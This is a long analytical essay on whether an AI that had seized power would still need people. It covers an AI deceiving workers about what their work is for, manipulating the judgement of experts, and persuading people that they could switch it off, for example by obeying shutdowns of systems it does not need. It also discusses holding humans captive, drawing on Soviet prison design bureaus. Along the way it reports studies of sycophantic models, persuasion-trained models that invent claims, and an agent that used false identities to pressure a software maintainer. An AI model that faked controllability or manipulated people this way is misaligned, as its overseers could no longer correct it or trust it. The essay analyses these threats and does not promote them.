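An AI that wanted high ratings would therefore do best to encourage false beliefs that people never discover. It might not need to invent them. In conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, Claude most often agreed too readily with what they already believed, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. Users usually asked for this agreement and then built on it.

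The ratings are limited evidence because they apply to whole conversations, and the study could not show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Companies also don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and can guide training. On prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting the answers the model scored highest did not much change how often such answers appeared.

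An AI can also deceive people to get their permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that, while trying to complete a test, used false identities to press a software maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. It is unclear whether the agent knew the maintainer was a real person.

The models in these studies flattered or misled people when that helped them get a rating, a sale or a finished task. This isn't evidence of a stable aim of ruling people, which an AI would pursue in many different situations, including ones where it brought no immediate reward. Williams and colleagues mostly rewarded their models over one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful. The results do show that training can produce manipulation without anyone intending it,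 and an AI that did want power could use the same methods.

### Lying about the work

Workers need accurate beliefs about how to do a job but not about what it is for. A technician who replaces a cooling pump has to know the pressure and the pipe size. She can still do the job well if she believes that the building stores hospital records when it actually houses the AI that has taken over her government. If she would have refused to work for that AI, it can lie to her and get a working pump for an ordinary wage, without needing guards to force her.

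The AI might not even have to lie. During the Second World War, most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Their employers told them little beyond what their jobs required.

An AI could also make a worker cheaper to employ by lying about her alternatives. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer only has to make the job as good as refusing it, and in practice a worker judges this by what she believes her alternatives are. If she could get 10 elsewhere but thinks she could get only 6, the AI can offer her a job worth 6. Without the lie, it would need 4 units of coercion to get her to accept that job.

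Deception is harder to use on people whose work requires judgement. An engineer designing a cooling system has to decide how much backup it needs and which faults matter most, and she may get these decisions wrong if the AI has misled her about the system's purpose. The AI could choose a cover story with similar requirements. It could also give her a detailed specification without explaining it, but then it would have to make some of those decisions itself.

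Human conspirators also run the risk that someone will reveal the secret. Suppose 1,000 people know it and each independently has a 0.1% chance of giving it away in any year. The secret then has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of lasting one year and less than a 1% chance of lasting five. An AI that did the planning itself would not have to tell anyone. It would still leave evidence, such as electricity use and deliveries of parts, but somebody would have to think to look for it.

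### Why misled judges are no use

Now suppose that the AI needs people's judgement. It wants to know whether a new alloy will crack within ten years, so it asks 101 metallurgists. Each is right 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so the AI adds up the chances of every such result:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), for *k* from 51 to 101

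Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. The answer is about 98%. On average about 61 judges will be right, so the majority is wrong only if that number falls by about 11 or more, which rarely happens when the judges' mistakes are independent.

If all 101 judges repeat a single source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. If the AI was that source, it learns nothing from the vote, because the judges are repeating what it told them. It might even end up worse off than if it hadn't asked, if it forgot where their opinion came from and took a vote of 101 to 0 as strong confirmation.

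Partial influence also does a lot of damage. Human judgement is most useful to the AI when its own view is wrong, so suppose that it is. Suppose also that each judge has some chance of repeating the AI's view and otherwise thinks independently, with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that the majority corrects the AI falls quickly:

| Chance that a judge repeats the AI | Chance that a judge is right | Chance that the majority is right |
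|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 54% | 79% |
| 20% | 48% | 34% |
| 30% | 42% | 5% |

A judge who has more than a one in six chance of repeating what the AI says is more likely to be wrong than right. Asking more such judges makes the majority less reliable.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasion can outweigh evidence. The experiment used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and was supposed to use only the evidence in the record. Another played a juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that probability.

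When a juror began at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards, to an average of about 96%. With an average that high, the juror cannot have given weak cases much lower probabilities than strong ones, so the prosecutor could learn very little about the evidence from the verdict. Invented claims in these trials also rose from about one per trial to more than six.

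Some of these invented claims were mistakes. When the researchers asked the prosecutors whether the claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising them as false. An AI that trained itself to win arguments might therefore damage its own grasp of the facts as well as other people's. The juror's belief also tended to change more when prosecutors argued logically, but the reward did not favour logical argument over dishonest methods. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for dishonest ones. The juror was a language model, so the numbers may not apply to people.

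Something similar could happen across a population if people learned from an AI and the AI learned from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which this loop, together with too much trust, can leave people confident in false beliefs. In its simulations, beliefs become less diverse before they become fixed. In real chatbot conversations, the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which the paper counts as partial support. An AI in such a loop might still have billions of people to consult but would get fewer and fewer independent opinions.

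An AI that needs honest judgement therefore has a selfish reason to let people think for themselves. It would have reason to withhold its own opinion until people had answered, to let them disagree, and perhaps to protect those who did. Line 5 of the dependence argument was missing the premise that people supply what the AI needs only while they are free. The AI's need for honest judgement comes closer to supplying that premise than anything Butler offered.

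But the AI only has to protect the judges it uses. If it knows which 20 of the 101 metallurgists repeated its view, it can ignore them, and the majority of the other 81 will still be right about 97% of the time. It could also avoid influencing a few thousand experts and manipulate everybody else. Williams and colleagues' models learned to treat some users differently from others in this way, although they did so to win ratings.

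### Misleading people about power

The AI could also mislead the people whose judgement it relies on, as long as it misled them only about things it doesn't need their judgement on. A metallurgist can give an honest and accurate opinion about an alloy while being completely wrong about who controls her country's electricity grid. The AI could therefore manipulate her beliefs about its power without interfering with her thinking about metal.

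An AI might want people to think that it is weaker than it is, or that they could switch it off at any time. It would also gain by convincing them that it doesn't need them, because people who think their help is worthless won't try to use it to bargain. In the earlier example, people could win concessions worth up to 30, because replacing them was the AI's least damaging alternative. If the AI could hide their bargaining power from them and lose only 5 by doing so, they could win at most 5, even though their judgement about alloys would be as useful as ever.

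Beliefs about power are also unusually hard to check. A metallurgist who is wrong about an alloy finds out when it cracks, but people who wrongly believe they could switch off an AI find out only when they try. They may see no reason to try while the AI treats them well. The AI could strengthen the belief by obeying orders to shut down systems it did not need.

However, it is hard to keep false beliefs from spreading to subjects on which the AI needs accurate input. An AI that wanted honest forecasts of electricity demand would have to consult people who might work out how much electricity it was using. It would be even harder to keep economists, security researchers and journalists well informed but wrong about who was in charge. The AI could feed them false data, but their conclusions would then be less useful. This loss would be greatest where people study the AI's resources, weaknesses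 and effects on society. The AI might accept that loss if it could get the same information from other machines.

An AI would also have to be persuasive enough to change people's beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

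The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The third experiment tested professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

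| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's lead over humans was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. Most people know very little about how much control an AI has over a power grid or a ministry, so they might be easier to persuade about that than about familiar political questions.

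In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. An AI that needed money or small favours might get them by asking persuasively, without threats.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, a persuader's total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at telling which persuaders had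 made things up.

Persuading someone with many true claims isn't necessarily manipulation. But if false claims work about as well as true ones and listeners can't tell them apart, a persuader has little to lose by lying. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so their results show what AI can do when asked, not whether it would choose to persuade people for its own ends.

The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One good conversation would therefore not mislead people about an AI's power for long, especially if others were telling them the truth.

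An AI that people consulted every day would have many chances to renew its persuasive effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues think its influence may depend on how often people talk with it. It could also answer their questions about the news and help them decide whom to trust, so it might influence them without winning an open argument. The participants in Hackenburg's study were paid volunteers who talked with strangers, so it is hard to predict how people would respond to an AI they had known for years. Limiting the length and speed of its messages might help people resist its persuasion, but they would have to impose the limit while they could still enforce it.

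## Could an AI keep people captive and still get useful work from them?

If persuasion stopped working, an AI could still hold people captive. Managed captivity means keeping people alive and productive without letting them leave or have political power. Captives might live as badly as factory-farmed hens or as comfortably as Butler's well-kept domestic animals. Their usefulness would depend on the work, since a frightened prisoner may be able to dig ditches well but not design bridges well.

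### Farms, caretakers and sealed worlds

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a hypothetical AI that values symmetry. Such an AI could build things far more symmetrical than people. Even if it had such an odd idea of symmetry that only humans qualified, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive or breed better ones. It would have no reason to let them walk around, since it could fit more of them into farms.

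The supplement compares these people to hens. Hens are still humanity's most efficient way to make eggs, and factory farms keep them in very unpleasant conditions because that gets the most eggs for the least money. Breeders have also changed the birds, and some chickens now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and a desire for eggs alone would never have produced it. Even this arrangement may not last for farm animals, since several companies are trying to make beef without cows.

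An AI could hold people captive and still get whatever they produce without much thought, such as cells, reflexes or quick reactions to pictures. It would have to provide food, space and a few guards.

An AI might choose to farm people even if they produced much more when free. Suppose a free person produces 100 and uses resources worth 50, while a captive produces 40 and uses 10. If the number of workers is limited, Domar's rule for masters applies, and the AI should prefer free people, because each leaves it with 50 and each captive leaves it with only 30. But if resources are limited instead, and the AI can raise as many people as it likes, 1,000 units of resources will support either 20 free people, who produce 2,000, or 100 captives, who produce 4,000. Egg farmers similarly care more about the cost of each egg than the output of each hen, because they can always hatch more hens. This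 reasoning works only when output adds up, as eggs do, and fails for work such as mathematical proofs, where many bad ones can't replace a good one.

In the online essay *Living with AGI*, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody imagines a more comfortable captivity. As in Vinge's idea of humanity as a backup, an AI might keep a small population of caretakers to repair it after a disaster its machines could not handle, such as a severe solar flare or a fault that spread through every automated system. In most years the caretakers would contribute nothing. The AI would still have to feed, house, train and watch them, and each extra person would add to the risk of a revolt.

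An AI that kept people captive so that they could restart it after a disaster would have reason to treat them well. If all their comforts came from the AI, they would want to get it running again. Their goodwill would matter even more because the same disaster might also disable their guards. The captives would then have enormous leverage for a few days, and the AI would have to rely on their not wanting to use it.

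The AI also could not make its captives too docile. A. Nobody argues that genetic or neurological changes might damage their ability to improvise, and that too much control could make them useless as caretakers. To keep the population small, the AI would have to decide who could have children, which would also cause trouble. A. Nobody points out that forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy caused widespread resentment. The AI might offer permission to have children as a reward, but the people it refused could become bitter.

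Contented caretakers would also need practice. If Lee is right that outsiders might take decades to restart chip factories from textbooks, a few thousand comfortable people who had never run one would be little help. A. Nobody calls the essay "a little weak" and concedes that an AI could almost certainly build machines to do the caretakers' job.

The essay then describes an enclosed "Garden of Eden 2.0", whose inhabitants grow up with no idea that people could live differently. An AI that wanted to watch natural human behaviour could use a similar world, like the planets with false skies in the replies to *AI Needs Us?*. It would get loyal caretakers or undisturbed behaviour, but it would have to invent a history and control every book and conversation for generations. It would also have to restrict science, since an astronomer might notice that the sky was wrong or a radio engineer might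 pick up a signal from outside. This makes a sealed world better for observing people than for asking their advice.

An AI that wanted to observe people might not need living captives. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, suggests that an AI might store records of people's brains and occasionally run digital copies of them in a controlled setting.

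### Threats for effort, rewards for care

An AI might accept worse intellectual work from people if keeping them captive suited it in other ways. Captivity does seem unlikely to improve their work. Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky* remarks that isolating researchers and arresting scientists at dawn "can hardly improve performance". A stronger objection is that captives could never do good intellectual work, because people need freedom to think well. It matters how much worse the work would be, and for which tasks.

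Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explains why masters used threats for some tasks and rewards for others. Every job needs both effort and care, but carrying ore takes mostly effort, while pruning a vine takes mostly care. An overseer can easily see who is carrying too little, and fear or anger can give people energy for physical work. But a frightened person concentrates badly, an angry one may do damage on purpose, and nobody may notice bad pruning until the harvest. Masters therefore did best to use threats and close supervision for work that needed mostly effort, and to supervise less and offer rewards, sometimes including freedom, for work that needed mostly care.

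A simple formula, which is not Fenoaltea's own, illustrates the trade-off. Let *E* be effort and *C* be care, and let *a* be a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for work that depends more on effort:

output = *E*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

Suppose threats produce 8 units of effort and 2 of care, while rewards produce 4 of each.

| Kind of work | *a* | Output under threats | Output with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
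| Mostly effort | 0.8 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Equal parts | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mostly care | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4 |

If guarding a worker costs 1 more than rewarding her, threats are worthwhile only when *a* is above about 0.66. If cameras made guarding cost 0.5 less than rewarding, threats would be worthwhile whenever *a* was above about 0.40. An AI with cheap surveillance might therefore use threats for many jobs in which a human master would offer rewards. Cameras could also catch some carelessness as it happened, but they would not show whether an engineer had thought hard about a problem.

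Mining fits Fenoaltea's model well. At Potosí, a silver-mining centre in colonial South America, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, many slave miners gained their freedom. This is also consistent with the model, because they collected precious metal from loose sediment, which takes more care than hauling rock.

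Careless workers can also do more damage when they handle valuable things. Fenoaltea estimated that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $200 of property that carelessness or malice could ruin, which was a quarter of the average price of a slave. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements in each slave's care were worth about as much as the slave. A captive technician in a modern chip factory might work beside a machine worth more than $100 million, so her captor would have a strong reason to keep her content.

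However, a captor can redesign a job so that it needs less care. According to the National Humanities Center, planters who used gang labour divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could supervise closely, and field hands worked in lockstep under the threat of the whip. An AI could similarly divide skilled trades into simple steps and direct workers through them by earpiece. Threats would then work for many jobs that now require judgement, as long as the AI already knew how to do them.

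Under the model, captives have only limited hope of release. Ordinary plantation slaves could hardly ever buy their freedom. John McDonogh, who did let his slaves buy theirs, ran a brickmaking and construction business that employed skilled craftsmen. He also turned down $5,000 for a man he had agreed to free for $600, so Fenoaltea suspects he was motivated more by charity than by profit.

### Engineers in Stalin's prisons

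The Soviet secret police imprisoned scientists and engineers in research bureaus known as sharashki and had them work mostly on weapons. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* explains that the Bolsheviks distrusted specialists who had trained before the revolution but still needed their experience, so they accused them of sabotage and made them work as prisoners.

David-Fox (2016), in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, summarises research on these bureaus by the historian Asif Siddiqi. They flourished in the early 1930s, during the Great Terror later that decade, and in the late 1940s, all periods when the state was also purging educated people. The bureaus caused conflict with the managers of Soviet industry, and the state temporarily disbanded them when the pressure on specialists eased after 1931. This timing suggests the bureaus existed because the police had arrested so many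 engineers, not because anyone had found that engineers worked better in prison.

Being useful could also get people arrested. Siddiqi describes how the secret police, who thought of forced labour as almost free, targeted professions they needed and "recruited" geologists for mining projects by arresting them. Leonid Kerber, an engineer imprisoned with the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, recalled that the police asked Tupolev to list the specialists he wanted. Tupolev tried to name only those he believed the police had already arrested.

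Imprisoned Soviet engineers produced good aircraft. Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitri Grigorovich designed the I-5 fighter in custody in 1930. The police arrested Tupolev in 1937 and held him in an ordinary prison for about a year. *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016) describes his transfer to a new prison bureau near Moscow, which had barracks, a kitchen and a design office. His team developed the Tu-2 bomber. Vladimir Petlyakov, also a prisoner, designed the Pe-2 dive bomber, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. Petlyakov was released in 1940. According to Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History*, the bureau moved to Omsk, in Siberia, to escape the German advance, and Tupolev was released in July 1941.

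Fenoaltea's model predicts this mixture of rewards and release, since aircraft design requires great care. Kerber remembered good food, proper beds and technical books, although the prisoners exercised in a cage on the roof. But the captors still used threats. Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, spent months in 1939 at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, and nearly died there. When he joined Tupolev's bureau in 1940, he already knew what would happen if he stopped being useful. He left custody in 1944 and later led the team that launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn moved the other way, from a sharashka near Moscow to a labour camp in Kazakhstan.

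These engineers did careful work while afraid, which Fenoaltea's model does not easily explain. Perhaps a distant punishment disturbs concentration less than an overseer with a whip does. Aircraft are also easy to test, so the captors would soon have discovered a design that didn't work.

The sharashki show that captives can do excellent engineering, but they don't show that captivity has no effect on the quality of their work. Tupolev was already famous when the police arrested him, and most of his colleagues had learned their trade outside prison. Other Soviet designers, including Sergei Ilyushin and Alexander Yakovlev, built successful aircraft without being prisoners, and nobody can know what Tupolev would have designed in the year he lost. The state also killed people it needed. In January 1938, it executed Ivan Kleymenov and Georgy Langemak, who ran the rocket institute where Korolev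 worked. An AI might be less wasteful than Stalin's police, but it could make similar mistakes if it misjudged who was dangerous or useful.

The results were worse in medicine. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* describes camp laboratories where scientists had to produce work that pleased the administrators. Their silence about the mass starvation and forced labour around them distorted their research. An AI that wanted accurate results might welcome the kind of findings these scientists left out, but its captives would not dare report them unless they believed that.

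Siddiqi also found that former prisoners came to dominate Soviet military research during the Cold War. Many kept the habits of the sharashki, including extreme secrecy, strict hierarchy and rigid reporting. Captivity can therefore affect how people work long after their release.

### Who is worth feeding?

Most Soviet prisoners fared far worse than the engineers. Golfo Alexopoulos, another historian whose work David-Fox summarises, found that camps in the Gulag, the Soviet forced-labour system, cut prisoners' food as they became too weak to work. Camps routinely released people who were about to die, which lowered the recorded death rate. Dan Healey, who studied the camps' doctors, gives more weight to their clinics and recovery teams, but he also finds that they reserved extra food for prisoners who might work again.

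David-Fox asks why a system built on prisoners' labour would not at least try to keep them healthy for longer. Alexopoulos answers that the supply of prisoners seemed inexhaustible, so the camps could use people up and replace them. The rational slave-owner Thompson describes would look after a worker only if it cost less than finding another. Aircraft designers were harder to replace than people who could dig.

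An AI that needed only a few rare specialists might therefore treat them well and everyone else badly.

Releasing captives can also expose a captor's secrets. The physicist Andrei Sakharov worked at a nuclear weapons centre that prisoners had built. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* recounts from his memoirs that about 50 of the prisoners, all former soldiers, escaped, and that three divisions of troops surrounded and killed them. The authorities then replaced prisoners who had long sentences and nothing to lose with people serving shorter ones. But the new prisoners would soon be free, and they knew where the secret site was. Sakharov wrote that the authorities therefore exiled them permanently to remote places when their sentences ended.

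An AI might have the same problem with captives who knew its weaknesses. The hope of release would make them easier to manage, but releasing them could endanger the AI. It could promise release and break the promise, as the Soviet authorities did, though other captives would stop believing such promises if they found out. Releasing captives would be less dangerous if the AI already controlled the outside world. Tupolev and Korolev went on working for the Soviet state after their release, partly because no other employer in the country built bombers or large rockets.

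### Time, money and permission to fail

Better evidence on freedom and creativity comes from research on free scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supports people more than particular projects. It appoints them for five years, usually tolerates failure at the first review, and lets them change direction. The US National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, typically gives shorter grants for specific projects and is less forgiving when results disappoint.

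The researchers studied 73 scientists whom the Hughes Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them mainly with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but did not get Hughes appointments. The institute chose people who were already doing well, so simply comparing the two groups' later papers would have been misleading. The researchers therefore gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the appointees, and measured how each group's output changed over time.

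A Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Appointees also had more failures, as one would expect if the appointments encouraged them to take risks. They were 35% more likely to publish papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work. Scientists with more time can recover from a few bad years, so they have less reason to choose safe projects than those who need a result within three years.

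The study cannot show that freedom alone caused the improvement. Hughes scientists also received more generous funding and a prestigious title, which might attract good students and extra citations. The institute's judges may have spotted promise that did not show up in earlier publications. The scientists' freedom was also limited, since the institute reviewed them and could end their appointments.

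### Three kinds of freedom

People who say good thinking needs freedom may mean the freedom to choose one's problems and methods, the freedom to leave, or a say in government, and the evidence differs for each.

| Group | Choice of problems and methods | Could leave | Had a share in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes scientists | Wide | Yes | Mostly |
| Scientists with ordinary US grants | Narrower | Yes | Mostly |
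| Soviet engineers outside prison under Stalin | Narrow | Rarely | No |
| Sharashka engineers | Narrow | No | No |

The two American groups differed in how freely they could choose their work, but members of both could resign and most could vote. Azoulay and his colleagues' results therefore support freedom of choice at work, though they are not evidence of what would happen if the same scientists could not leave their laboratories.

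Comparing Tupolev's bureau with Yakovlev's is a poor test of how the freedom to leave affects work, because even the nominally free workers were partly captive. From 1940, Soviet law made it a crime for ordinary workers to quit their jobs without permission. David-Fox notes that prisoners and free specialists worked side by side in the sharashki, and that historians doubt whether any labour under Stalin was truly free.

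There is even less evidence that scientists need a share in government to do good work. Many foreign researchers in American laboratories cannot vote in the United States, and few people would claim that this makes their experiments worse. Soviet mathematicians and physicists did some of the best work in the world without free elections. An optimist could reply that science does better where people can criticise the authorities, and Soviet biology supports this. In 1948, Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and geneticists lost their laboratories and posts. But the geneticists most needed permission to disagree about genetics, which an AI that wanted accurate biology could allow without letting anyone vote.

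Stalin's treatment of physicists shows how narrow such permission can be. Officials planned a 1949 conference to attack relativity and quantum mechanics on ideological grounds, then cancelled it. According to one account in David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the head of the nuclear project had warned that the bomb depended on both theories. Stalin reportedly said of the physicists, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." He let them use modern physics because he wanted the bomb, and he could have withdrawn that permission at any time.

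An AI could grant its captives the same kind of freedom. It could let metallurgists choose their own experiments, give them ten years to succeed, and reward them even when they failed. By Pettit's standard, the AI would still dominate them, because it could withdraw all of this at will.

The optimist's best response is that captives would know this too. The Hughes Institute can encourage risky research partly because scientists trust it to tolerate failure, and they can find another employer if it doesn't. A captive who might be sent back to a gold mine has good reason to choose a safe project. Letting captives choose their work may therefore be less useful to the AI if they cannot leave. This is plausible, but neither the Soviet nor the American evidence tests it. The AI could also earn trust without letting anyone go, by keeping its promises to unsuccessful researchers for many years. That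 would give later researchers a reason to take risks, even though they could not force the AI to keep its promises to them.

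## Would an AI support only the human activities it uses?

Selective cultivation means supporting the human activities that yield useful input and letting the others decline. An AI could do this by letting people live where they liked while controlling what they could earn a living from. It would not have to guard captives or persuade them to trust its promises.

Suppose an AI controls most of the world's wealth and has a use for new ideas about metals but not for local history. It works out which activities help it, perhaps by checking whether its predictions get worse when it ignores what metallurgists wrote that year. It then pays metallurgists well, gives them prizes and shows their work to large audiences. It does nothing to historians, but their grants run out, their journals lose readers and ambitious students choose metallurgy. If 5% of historians leave the field each year and nobody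 replaces them, 1,000 historians become about 360 after twenty years and fewer than 80 after fifty.

The students choose freely among the available careers, and many will enjoy metallurgy, but the AI's needs determine which careers are available. If people later wanted to study more history, they would have few teachers left and little money to train new ones. They would have lost control over the direction of their culture even though nobody had coerced them.

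Human funders also shape culture. Governments spend far more on physics than on poetry, and publishers drop books that don't sell. But there are many funders with different aims, and voters and customers have some influence over them. A historian who can't get state funding can try a university, a church or a wealthy donor. If one AI controlled most of the money and turned her down, she would have to do her research in her spare time. Spare time is enough for some activities, such as singing and chess, which people will do without anyone's support. A newspaper or a parliament takes up many people's working hours, so it depends much more on its funders.

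### Why would an AI have to do anything?

An AI might collect whatever people produced without supporting the activities behind it. This would fail if the AI's presence made people produce less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which good advice from AI has this effect.

In the model, people need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge is about one case, such as a patient's symptoms, and is useless to a doctor who does not understand the disease. A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She does this for the patient, because her contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her. When an AI gives her accurate advice about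 the patient, she has less reason to work the problem out, so she adds less to general knowledge. In the basic version of the model, the AI adds no general knowledge of its own.

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and old treatments stop working. Let *X* be the present stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the facts they share. Let *L* be what the whole community's learning adds in one period, and let *d* measure how much the world changes between periods. The next period's stock, *X*′, is given by

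1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *L*) + *d*.

For example, if *d* is 0.1 and *X* is 5, the community has to add 5 through learning each period to keep *X* at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI advice cuts that learning to 1, *X* falls to 3.75 in the next period and eventually settles at about 2.7.

In the full model, the stock of general knowledge can fall further, because people learn less when they have less general knowledge to apply. Whether the fall stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their learning when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. Once the stock is small, reducing it tenfold reduces the learning needed to maintain it about a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 2, people's actual learning drops only tenfold, so the stock recovers. If it is 6, their learning drops a thousandfold, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

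With an elasticity below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same positive level, though more accurate AI lowers that level. With an elasticity above 4, a community can keep its knowledge only if it starts with enough and the AI is not too accurate. Beyond a certain accuracy, every community loses all its general knowledge, and the AI's excellent advice becomes worthless because nobody can use it. As the AI improves, people's welfare therefore rises and then falls. Pooling human knowledge across a larger community always helps.

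An elasticity above 4 is very high. It means that if the reward for learning fell by 10%, people would cut their learning by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that the model's conclusions depend heavily on this figure and that the original paper does not estimate it. They add that people might put the effort they save into harder problems and so contribute more to general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model also treats each generation as identical people who do not overlap with the next. Real societies have old people who teach the young, and a few enthusiasts who would study their subject even without a reward. Learning may also decline less in professions with compulsory training, where, according to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), AI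 would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it.

There is some evidence that people are sharing less of what they learn. On Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter, compared with similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi warn that programmers may instead be working through the same problems in private, for instance in conversations with chatbots. Other programmers would still lose access to the answers. But an AI that could read the conversations would lose nothing, so it would have no reason of its own to revive the public discussion.

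If people stopped learning things the AI needed, it would have to pay them to study or give them less help. Acemoglu and colleagues work out a policy of the second kind, in which a regulator blocks AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then allows it again but permanently limits its accuracy. An AI could apply the same policy to itself, one subject at a time. For example, it could make metallurgists solve their own problems while giving everyone else its best advice. If it advised ministers and voters extremely well, they would have little reason to learn how to run a country, and after a few generations people might not know how.

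The model can also include machine-made knowledge, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. This stops general knowledge from disappearing completely, but more accurate advice still reduces it. An AI that could make some of its own discoveries would have reason to support human work in fewer subjects.

### Why would an AI need people to differ?

People can keep learning and still all produce much the same thing. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model what this would do to cultures that improve by copying and varying earlier work. In each round, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and the next round copies the best of those. If everyone copies a person with skill *z*, the best of *N* copies has an average skill of about

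*z* − *α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.58),

where *α* measures how much people usually lose in copying and *β* measures how widely the results vary. A culture advances if the gain from variation is larger than the loss from copying.

The model assumes that AI reduces both *α* and *β*. People can use AI as a complement, by asking it for suggestions and doing most of the work themselves, or as a substitute, by letting it do most of the work. Using it as a substitute reduces mistakes more, but also makes the results more alike. In one comparison, complements cut *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%, while substitutes cut both by half. Suppose that without AI *α* is 4 and *β* is 1, and that 1,000 people all use AI in the same way:

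| Use of AI | Average person, compared with the person copied | Best of 1,000, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| Complement | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| Substitute | −1.7 | +1.7 |

The average person does best in the short run by using AI as a substitute. But after ten rounds, the best work has improved by about 17 in a population that uses AI this way, compared with 39 in one that uses it as a complement. In the simulations, where only a tenth of people used AI at first, the population with complement users initially fell behind the one with substitute users, then overtook it after 18 rounds.

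People in the model adopt the habits of those who do better, so in a mixed population everyone ends up using AI as a substitute. Zhong and colleagues then divided the population into groups whose members dealt mostly with one another. Groups that used AI as a complement had time to build up their advantage, and other groups copied them. This happened only when the groups were well separated. In one set of simulations, people had to do more than 90% of their learning about how to use AI within their own group.

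Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on assumptions with little direct evidence. There is some evidence that AI makes people's creative work more alike, but researchers have not shown that this slows cultural progress over many generations. AI might also help people go through the rounds so fast that culture would reach a very high level before stalling.

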